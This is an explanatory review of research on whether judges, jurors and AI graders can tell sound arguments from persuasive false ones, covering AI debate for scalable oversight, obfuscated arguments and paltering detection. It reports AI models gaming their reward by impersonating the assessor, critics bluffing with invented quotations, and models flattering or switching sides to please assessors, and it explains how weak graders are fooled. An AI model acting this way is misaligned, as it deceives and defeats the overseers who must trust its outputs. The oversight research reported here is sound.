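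The search case suggests the opposite, since judges seem to have ignored an outcome the officer couldn't have known beforehand. But other experiments found that judges more readily call conduct negligent or reckless once they know it caused an accident. None of the seven cases included anything like the inaudible recording that mock jurors ignored, so the study can't show whether judges are as good as jurors at ignoring evidence they know is unreliable.

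### Comparing judges with other people

Wistrich and colleagues tested no jurors, so their experiments alone can't show whether judges do better than jurors. Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information on judges*, gave a civil case to judges and to people eligible for jury service. Some participants learned that the defendant had taken safety measures after the accident, and that a judge had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence influenced both groups to a similar extent. This is the most direct evidence that judges have no special ability to disregard information, but the experiment covered only one kind of inadmissible evidence. The judges were also following another judge's ruling, which they may have resented more than a ruling of their own.

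In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and compared their answers with those of state judges. The judges made fewer errors in assessing damages, had more accurate beliefs about risk, and were less likely to expect companies to eliminate all risk. Their training or experience may help them reason about evidence they are allowed to use, even if it doesn't help them ignore inadmissible evidence.

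Jury trials have an advantage even if judges and jurors are equally easy to influence, because a judge can keep evidence from a jury but can't avoid seeing it themselves. For this reason, Wistrich and colleagues recommend jury trials over bench trials. When a judge does decide a case, they recommend that a different judge handle the settlement talks.

### Sympathy and dislike

In *Heart Versus Head*, the same team (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) later tested whether judges' feelings about the people in a case affect their legal rulings. Thousands of judges from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands took part, according to the team's summary in Reason. Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, objects that the researchers set up a false choice between emotion and reason, and that their experiments don't address the role of judicial emotion more broadly. But Maroney accepts that the experiments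 provide strong evidence that simply liking or disliking someone can sway rulings that should depend only on the law.

People can also interpret a legal exception to suit the outcome they want. Temple Law School's *Reducing Judicial Crime-Severity Bias In Motion Decision-making* describes an experiment in which lay people acted as judges and ruled on an illegal police search. If the search exposed someone selling heroin to high school students, participants tended to decide that the police would inevitably have found the drugs anyway, which made the evidence admissible. If an identical search exposed someone selling marijuana to cancer patients, they were over three times more likely to exclude the evidence. In the earlier search case, a murder weapon didn't noticeably sway real judges. Legal training may therefore help, but the two experiments asked different legal questions.

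### Agreement without an answer key

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided real cases that juries heard. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, while the jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. Almost fifty years later, *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, found nearly the same rate of agreement. It also found that judges were more likely than juries to convict when the evidence was of middling strength.

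These studies can't show who was right, because nobody has an independent record of which defendants were guilty. Kalven and Zeisel's explanation for the difference, as described in *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), is that close cases free jurors to act on values outside the law. Judges may also convict more often because they know about evidence they kept from the jury. That knowledge could make them more accurate or more biased, depending on the evidence.

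Spencer (2006) shows that agreement rates can still provide information about accuracy without assuming the judge is correct. When judge and jury disagree about guilt, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree in 22% of cases, their average error rate is at least 11%. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, each is right about 87% of the time, because both would then be right in 76% of cases and both wrong in 2%.

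But judges and juries probably make related mistakes, since a convincing liar can fool both in the same case. If both were wrong in 10% of cases instead of 2%, the same 78% agreement would imply an average accuracy of only 79%. Spencer concludes that simple estimates of accuracy based on agreement tend to be too high under plausible conditions.

### Judges as screeners of science

Experiments on expert evidence avoid this problem because the researchers decide which studies are sound and which are flawed. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges about the screening role that *Daubert* gave federal judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported this role, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong), and only 4% clearly understood error rates.

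In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff had judges read about an expert's research for a workplace harassment case. Some read about a sound study, and others about one that lacked a control group, had a confound (a second factor that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the outcome. Of all the judges, 17% said they would admit the evidence, and neither the study's quality nor whether it had been peer reviewed affected their decisions.

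Judges with scientific training did somewhat better at rating the studies. They rated the sound study higher and the confounded one lower than untrained judges did. But training made no difference to how judges rated the study without a control group or the one open to experimenter bias.

Nearly two decades later, Chorn and Kovera (2019) gave 111 judges a case in which a psychologist had measured someone's intelligence. The test was either reliable or unreliable, and in one version the psychologist had expected a particular result. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that these differences affected neither the judges' decisions to admit the evidence nor their ratings of its quality. The judges admitted even the flawed evidence at high rates. They were much more willing to admit evidence than the judges in the earlier experiment, but both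 groups admitted sound and flawed science about equally often. If that holds in real courts, a judge's decision to admit a study is a poor guide to its quality.

Like judges, jurors seem to have trouble evaluating expert evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera writes that jurors do not perform much better at this than judges or lawyers. Mock jurors have missed confounds and experimenter bias, though they noticed missing control groups in some experiments.

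*Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, says that judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers struggle to recognise flawed forensic reports and look less closely at those from well-known institutions. People who can't assess a method may rely on the reputation of whoever used it. Reputation may be a good guide to an institution's usual work, but it won't help a judge spot the occasional report that is wrong.

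## Does an opposing advocate help people tell sound arguments from empty ones?

An opposing advocate often helps, mainly when the assessor can check the disputed point. Judges and jurors frequently miss flaws in expert evidence, but an opponent has a strong reason to look for them, and adversarial trials depend on this. A false case should be easier to attack than a true one, because its advocate has to explain away evidence that supports the true one.

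In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the idea to AI by proposing *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and an assessor picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, opposition should increase the truth advantage, and training models to win debates should encourage them to tell the truth.

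### One round of debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with human persuaders, most of them from a university debating team. The persuaders could read a science fiction story that the assessor could not, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it.

In an invented example, the question is why a pilot abandoned her ship. The true answer is that her commander ordered her out, and the false one is that the engine failed. The assessor first states how likely each answer seems. Each persuader then writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of those characters can be quotations from the story, and the software marks these quotations as genuine. One persuader quotes the commander's order, and the other quotes a line about the engine coughing. After reading both statements,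 the assessor updates the probabilities, asks questions, and decides whether to continue. In the next round, the persuader defending the true answer can quote the story's next line after the one about the coughing, in which the engine recovers.

In *consultancy*, a single persuader has twice as much space to argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. If that answer is engine failure, nobody has a reason to mention that the engine recovered. The assessor can ask questions, but has to think of the right one without having read the story.

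The assessors' score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before any penalty, someone who assigned it 80% scored −0.32, and someone who assigned it 50% scored −1. Assessors do best by stating their real beliefs, and the penalty discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. In consultancy with human persuaders, the average score was −1.24, so assessors would have done better by answering 50% at the start, which scores −1.

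### The first experiments

Early tests were discouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) concluded that debate might even make people less accurate, particularly if they had little incentive to abstain when unsure. Michael and colleagues got better results by letting assessors question the persuaders and decide when to stop. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used the same kind of task with AI persuaders.

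| Persuader | Assessor | Accuracy unaided | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Because persuaders defended the truth half the time, the truth advantage is twice the percentage accuracy minus 100. For Khan's human assessors, this was 76 points in debate and 56 in consultancy. A silent persuader would have got 20.

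Debate brought no benefit with GPT-4 in 2023 because the model was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Assessors were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued alone for a right one. Human consultants defending wrong answers misled assessors 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also examined the mistakes assessors made when the persuaders were human. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the assessor had failed to draw the key evidence out of a dishonest persuader. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest persuader had overlooked useful evidence that a more skilled persuader might have found. A quarter of the debate mistakes came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The researchers added consultancy partway through the study, so the comparison with debate was not fully controlled.

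To test whether more skilled persuaders would help, Khan and colleagues had models write up to 32 drafts of each argument and had another model pick the most convincing. As persuaders got better at winning, an AI assessor became more accurate in debate, where persuaders had an opponent, but less accurate in consultancy, where they argued alone. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argued well for true answers, so the extra drafts mostly improved their arguments for false ones. In debate, the persuader defending the truth benefited more from the extra skill. The debate result is more encouraging than the one-sided results of Jones and colleagues, who suspect that the truth advantage will shrink as models become more persuasive.

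### When nothing is hidden

In these experiments, the assessor was at a disadvantage because they hadn't read the story, and an opponent could quote the passages they were missing. But an AI system may also know more or reason better than its assessor, and quotations can't always make up for that.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using AI models as assessors. In some tasks, the persuaders could read an article that was hidden from the assessor. In others, such as mathematics and logic, the assessor had the same information as the persuaders. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the persuader is wrong half the time. Compared with the assessor answering alone, which is a more demanding test, debate improved accuracy on the hidden-article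 tasks, except with the weakest assessor. On the other tasks, it helped a little or not at all. More skilled persuaders raised accuracy less than in Khan's experiment, and the truth advantage showed no clear trend on the tasks without a hidden article.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had a strong model write a computer program or solve a grid puzzle. Another copy of that model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the weaker model's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. Two of the three pairings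 that improved used models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The critic helped when it was better than the assessor at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the assessor checked its claims. In the pairings where it did not help, the critic was only about as good as the assessor, and once it had spoken, the assessor did much less checking and instead summarised the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially since the pairings that benefited were also the most capable. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single independent critique may be enough for tasks like these.

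### Honest mistakes

Debate was founded on an assumption about lying, but a model can also defend a falsehood that it believes. Kenton and colleagues approximated sincere persuasion by selecting the cases in which a persuader's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. In consultancy, the assessor accepted these answers about equally often whether they were right or wrong.

With an opponent, assessors were much better at noticing when the persuader was wrong, but somewhat worse at recognising when it was right. The comparison is imperfect because the questions the persuader got wrong were probably harder than average. Still, this result is some of the most useful evidence for debate, because a model that is sincerely mistaken may still argue well.

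In 2025, Carro and colleagues found that models argued more successfully for their own views. They also described to each model an assessor who would probably disagree with its view, then let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the assessor to favour, and GPT-4o and o3 did so more often when they faced an opponent than when they argued alone. Facing an opponent evidently doesn't stop a model from telling assessors what they want to hear.

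Carro and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to compare individual arguments without knowing which matched the persuader's view. It rated those that went against the persuader's view as clearer and more relevant, even though they did worse in the debates. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's own belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. Either way, a high quality rating did not indicate that an argument matched the persuader's view.

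### Assessors who already have a view

Readers of an unfamiliar story have no reason to favour either answer, but people often come to a dispute with strong opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after reading arguments from GPT-4o. Hearing both sides (debate) raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while hearing only one (consultancy) left it about the same, at 61% before and 60% after.

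When GPT-4o argued alone, it persuaded people who initially disagreed with it 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. But those people had started out right more often than wrong, so it moved them from a right answer to a wrong one in about 71 sessions and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 62.

Debate mainly protected people with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies. Their final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

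*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent persuader, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and roughly half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and fell from 51% to 49% with consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so even people who changed their answers at random would have improved. If everyone in a group of that size, about 90 people, simply guessed, the group would score 58% or better roughly one time in eleven.

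Accuracy rose from 46% to 65% when the researchers combined several people's votes after the debate, weighting each vote by that person's confidence. Having participants discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Debate did not consistently help AI assessors. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but reduced that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Lone copies with the true belief gave in to the majority more often (26%) than lone copies with the false belief (18%). The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. Identical assessors can therefore agree because they share a bias, and an evaluator might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

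### Arguments too tangled to refute

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes this as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which came up in their experiments with human debaters. Suppose a persuader supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and finding it would take an enormous amount of work. An opponent who can challenge only one claim has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. The assessor can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because a sound argument with 100 steps would look the same.

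One reply is to require persuaders to write out every step in a form that a person can check, but the result could be far too long for even an AI system to produce (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the opponent's job. One model, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then choose a claim and mark its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

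If the flaw is so well hidden that the prover can't find it either, the prover can't reliably show that any estimate is wrong. In the example, the estimator might give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which is too low to accept the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without needing much more computation.

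But this method also rejects some sound arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable even if every step is true, since lowering each probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's from 100% to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they consider rejecting a sound argument safer than accepting a false one. It could be a serious drawback in subjects where good arguments are long and delicate. They also had to correct their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem. The corrected proof describes idealised debaters, so experiments are still needed to test whether real models would behave this way.

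*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models first work together to try to settle their disagreement or narrow it to one specific point. The assessor then checks the result. This could spare the assessor a long exchange between experts, but it protects against a dishonest model no better than debate does.

### Empty rhetoric on both sides

Having an opponent doesn't stop either side from using flattery, false confidence or sheer length. Khan and colleagues removed different parts of the arguments before showing them to an AI assessor. The assessor was most accurate when it saw only quotations from the story, less accurate when it also saw the persuaders' own words, and least accurate when it saw only those words. The persuaders' commentary therefore helped the false side more than the true one. Much of the benefit that researchers might credit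 to opposition came from verified quotations.

Training can make the rhetoric worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, the assessor, accepted its solutions. Without an opponent, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the assessor. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and the assessor was getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

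In another version, the model also learned to act as a critic, with a higher reward when the assessor rejected a solution. This kept the assessor reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model was rewarded for correct answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, whereas without a critic it fell as training continued. This stability could matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

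However, the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it won almost every time by writing at length. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but also left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the assessor, even a critic with a word limit learned to bluff. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the problem, and the assessor often believed it. Letting the other side reply made the assessor more accurate, though the replies also used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually teach models to exploit the assessor unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. This fits the earlier experiment, in which a debater instructed to deceive eventually won debates against an informed opponent.

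The researchers also rewarded a critic for convincing the assessor of the right verdict, whichever side it favoured. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model easily learned to recognise correct solutions when that was its only task. Persuading a weak assessor was evidently much harder than recognising the right answer.

### Cross-examination and opposing experts in court

In *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional ways to challenge weak expert testimony that a judge has admitted. Experiments with mock jurors give mixed evidence that these methods work. In a 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, participants read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution, which made them more likely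 to convict whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. Even when the opposing expert criticised the defence expert's methods, participants were no better at telling sound research from flawed research. The opposing testimony was therefore truth-neutral, since it made jurors more sceptical of experts in general.

Cross-examination did better in a 2015 experiment by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera, where it helped mock jurors notice that a study lacked a control group. A missing control group is easy to explain, and jurors can confirm it from the expert's own description of the study. But cross-examination can expose the flaw only if the lawyer has noticed it.

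## Can the text of an argument reveal that it would work for a falsehood too?

The text of an argument can only partly reveal whether it would work for a falsehood too. An evaluator who reads closely can catch false statements and spot moves, such as compliments, that would suit the opposite conclusion equally well. But the evaluator can rarely tell from the text what the writer left out, and can't tell which parts persuaded readers. These gaps matter most when there is no opponent to fill them.

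### Checking each claim

The most direct method is to split an argument into claims and check each one. In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was promoting a conspiracy theory or arguing against it. Another AI system, which could search the web, then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The table shows the results of all three studies, with claims that scored below 40 counted as clearly false. In each cell, the first figure is for conversations that promoted a theory and the second is for those that argued against one.

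| Model | Average accuracy score | Clearly false claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed (Study 1) | 65, 77 | 26.5%, 11.8% | +13.6, −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o (Study 2) | 68, 87 | 22.8%, 4.5% | +11.9, −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate (Study 3) | 86, 90 | 5.9%, 4.0% | +4.6, −11.0 |

The instruction weakened the case for the conspiracies and left the case against them about as strong as before. The model failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it started by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points across that 15%. The remaining figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points when the model did promote the theory. By this rough calculation, about half of the lost persuasion came from the model not promoting the theory and half from weaker arguments.

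Checking claims would also have helped an evaluator much less in Study 3. In Study 2, claims made for a conspiracy theory were five times as likely to be clearly false as claims made against one, but in Study 3 they were only one and a half times as likely. Even without the instruction, the model could persuade people without many falsehoods. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2.

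Costello and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The model could pick out suggestive facts, drop their context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Outright false claims may explain some of the effect, since Study 3 still had roughly two clearly false claims for every three conversations promoting a theory. But an argument can evidently be wrong overall even when each of its claims is accurate.

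Checking the logic as well as the facts doesn't solve this. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a couple who have a fight and break up. If one of them had decided to leave before the fight, a sentence that leads readers to blame the fight is misleading, even though it is compatible with the facts. Splitting a text into small claims can make such implications harder to see. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of tools that verify claims using formal logic, found no criterion that guarantees the split preserves truth, and notes that even a split that does may lose what the text implied. Arithmetic is easier to check. One tool in the survey, which checks financial claims against filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and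 92.

Omissions are hard to find because the evidence for them is outside the text. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw only a claim and its immediate context could often work out how readers would interpret it and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when that depended on missing information.

An evaluator who has the full record can do better. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), an AI auditor receives a persuader's arguments and a numbered list of all the real evidence in the case. It marks each item the persuader used and flags any witness, document, date or number not on the list. The unmarked items are the evidence the persuader left out, so an evaluator could check whether they support the opposite conclusion. This method requires a complete list of the evidence, which few real disputes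 have.

Some researchers look for dishonesty in a model's internal activity instead of its text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this to detect statements that the model believes are false. It deliberately excludes statements that are true but misleading, and it also wouldn't help with a model that is sincerely wrong.

### Which moves go with truth and which with success

Evaluators can also classify how an argument persuades. Jones and colleagues had a language model apply 14 yes-or-no tags to all 3,563 of their conversations, and two people tagged a sample of 140. Ten tags described the persuader's moves, such as using mathematics, citing experts or flattering the listener, and four described the listener's behaviour.

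Models argued somewhat differently for true and false answers. The odds that a model used mathematics were 0.38 times as high when its answer was false. For example, a model that used mathematics in half of its conversations for true answers would use it in about 28% of those for false ones. Mathematics would then be useful but weak evidence that the answer was true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Models also appealed to scientific and logical principles more often when they were right. When they were wrong, they more often acknowledged the listener's view before contradicting it.

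Different tags were associated with success. When the listener initially disagreed, flattery was associated with 1.55 times the odds of success, after accounting for whether the answer was true and how confident the listener was. At that ratio, a model that succeeded 70% of the time without flattery would succeed about 78% of the time with it. Misleading statements had a similar association (1.51), and mathematics had no significant association. Appeals to authority and acknowledging the listener's view were both linked to failure.

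These are correlations, and some may arise because the model is reacting to the listener. For example, a model may acknowledge an objection because the listener is resisting. In opening messages, when the model had little to react to, only flattery predicted success.

A more basic drawback of the deception tags is that an evaluator can't fully apply them without already knowing the answer. Models were tagged for false statements in 94% of conversations when they defended a false answer and 7% when they defended a true one, but that tag also covered repeating the assigned answer when it was wrong. The tag for misleading statements similarly covered urging the listener to choose a wrong option.

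Human coders also agreed poorly about what was misleading. Their score of 0.36 is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each marked 40% of conversations as misleading, they would agree by chance on 52% of conversations (both yes on 16%, both no on 36%). A kappa of 0.36 would then mean that they agreed on about 69%. Kappa for the other tags ranged from 0.48 to 0.86.

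A warning sign can also become less common when developers release a new model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered listeners in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. But GPT-5 was still very persuasive, and it made misleading statements more often when defending false answers (84% versus 66%). A detector that relied on flattery would have rated GPT-5 as much safer.

Asking an AI system to look for these features has the same limits. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives an AI evaluator definitions of empty rhetoric, paltering, unverified claims and "weasel words", which include qualifiers such as "might" and "could". To recognise paltering, the evaluator must notice context that the text leaves out. Counting weasel words could also penalise honest writers for saying "might" when they are unsure.

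Training a detector on known true and false statements may only teach it the writing habits of whoever wrote them. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses truthfulness tests in which true and false answers differ in surface features. One of its examples pairs the true answer, that cracking knuckles creates harmless gas bubbles in the joint, with a longer false answer that cracking "does not typically pass without consequence". A detector that had learned to associate length or cautious wording with truth would pick the false answer.

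### Reversing the conclusion

A more direct test is to keep the form of an argument, reverse its conclusion, and see whether it still convinces. Suppose an AI system reports on an update to a program:

"You've asked exactly the right question. Experienced engineers will recognise this as the kind of update that makes a program more stable. Weekly crashes fell from 40 to 25 after we installed it."

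An evaluator changes "more stable" to "less stable" and shows each version to a different group. The compliment and the appeal to engineers fit either conclusion, but the crash figures contradict the new one. If the reversed version persuades nearly as well, readers were probably not relying on the figures.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the reversed version may change the facts. A dishonest persuader could write that crashes rose from 25 to 40, and a reader without access to the records couldn't tell that this was false. If the figures stay fixed, the test is whether readers notice that the evidence and conclusion disagree. An argument may do well on that test but badly when the figures can change, because readers then have to detect invented evidence. The second test is closer to the danger an evaluator faces.

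Readers' expectations can distort the comparison by creating a gap that looks like an effect of the evidence. Suppose the original argument convinces 70% of readers and the reversed version convinces 50%. If 45% of people who read only a bare statement that the update helped believe it, and 25% of those who read only that it did harm believe that, then each argument has added 25 percentage points. The whole gap between the two versions comes from what people already expected of updates.

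Testing whether readers still accept an argument when its conclusion is reversed doesn't detect paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Suppose an argument cites a real drop in crashes to show that a program has become more reliable, but crashes fell only because fewer people used it that week. Readers would reject the reversed conclusion because it conflicts with the figures, so the test would wrongly suggest that the original argument works only because its conclusion is true. The result also applies only to readers like those who took part.

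*Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) used a related test to examine whether models could reason. It gave them artificial arguments with the conclusion missing, then measured how often they supplied the correct ending and how often the opposite. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing persuasion. It gave 14 AI graders (models that assess other models' answers) an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the steps by which a model had reached the answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

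| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | 1.33 |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 1.24 |
| Reasoning steps | 88.3% | 71.4% | 1.24 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 1.25 |

Cai and colleagues found that, on average, every kind of explanation made graders more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They found no clear change in d-prime, which measures how well graders tell the two apart, so the explanations mainly lowered the threshold for acceptance. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect.

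To persuade graders, an explanation had to support the particular answer. Generic text made graders slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. Graders responded to relevant content, but it barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

How rhetorical the arguments sounded did not indicate which ones were dangerous. Three models rated the rhetoric produced by each technique from 1 to 5, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique reduced AI graders' rejection of wrong answers. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, reduced it by 15.2 points, and packing in information, the least rhetorical, reduced it by 14.4. A plain justification reduced it about as much as the average persuasive argument did. This is strong evidence against relying on an argument's style, at least with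 AI graders and questions about images.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. When the model was wrong, participants who saw only an explanation were right 17.2% of the time, compared with 21.8% for those who saw neither an explanation nor sources. Those who saw only sources did best, at 31.8%. They also spent more time on the task, so the sources may have helped by giving them something to check.

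### Tone

Other experiments change how an argument sounds but keep its position or reasoning the same. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) compared emotional arguments with calmer versions that took the same side. In more than half of cases, the change didn't affect people's judgements. When it did, emotion made an argument more convincing more often than it made it less convincing. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) added emotional wording to fallacious arguments and found that people became worse at spotting the fallacies. Since the added wording was meant to leave the reasoning unchanged, it gave people no better reason to accept the conclusion.

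A friendly, conversational tone can also make false advice seem more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment at Penn State by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it a question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational.

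Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a warning or a way to check the answer. One group saw only an icon warning of possible errors, another had an optional button to verify the information, and a third had to click a button before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice verified the information, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so their lower trust wasn't necessarily due to what they found. Since the icon alone didn't lower trust, the results suggest that a general warning does little unless people act on it.

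All the advice in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether a conversational tone helps false advice more than true advice. The tone seems likely to help both, since true advice can be written the same way.

Training a model to sound friendly can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after such training. When users stated a mistaken belief along with their question, the warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. If a developer has trained for warmth in this way, a warm tone may be a sign of lower accuracy, but it would be a poor guide to any single answer because a warm model still gets many answers right.

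### AI graders

Evaluators increasingly use AI systems to inspect arguments, so it matters whether these systems are easy to persuade. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a 2026 test in which Marvin Slepian's team gave seven models repeated false claims and increasingly argumentative prompts. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, where an evaluator would also find it hardest to notice that a model had given in. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers named "reverberation".

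These models are old by late 2026, and four of them corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret, so its ranking may be weak evidence of what it would accept. The team also tested models in conversation, not as graders.

Newer graders can still be misled, even on questions they can answer. Cai and colleagues selected easy questions that their graders answered correctly 93% of the time, then asked the graders to assess deliberately wrong answers. The graders rejected 84% of these answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive one. The effects varied a lot on the main set of questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

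Length is the best-known source of bias in AI graders, but it affects them differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of the same answers. Three graders preferred the padded versions, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, all of them usually chose the longer one. Preferring length is therefore a mistake only when the extra words add nothing, and evaluators have to test the particular grader they use.

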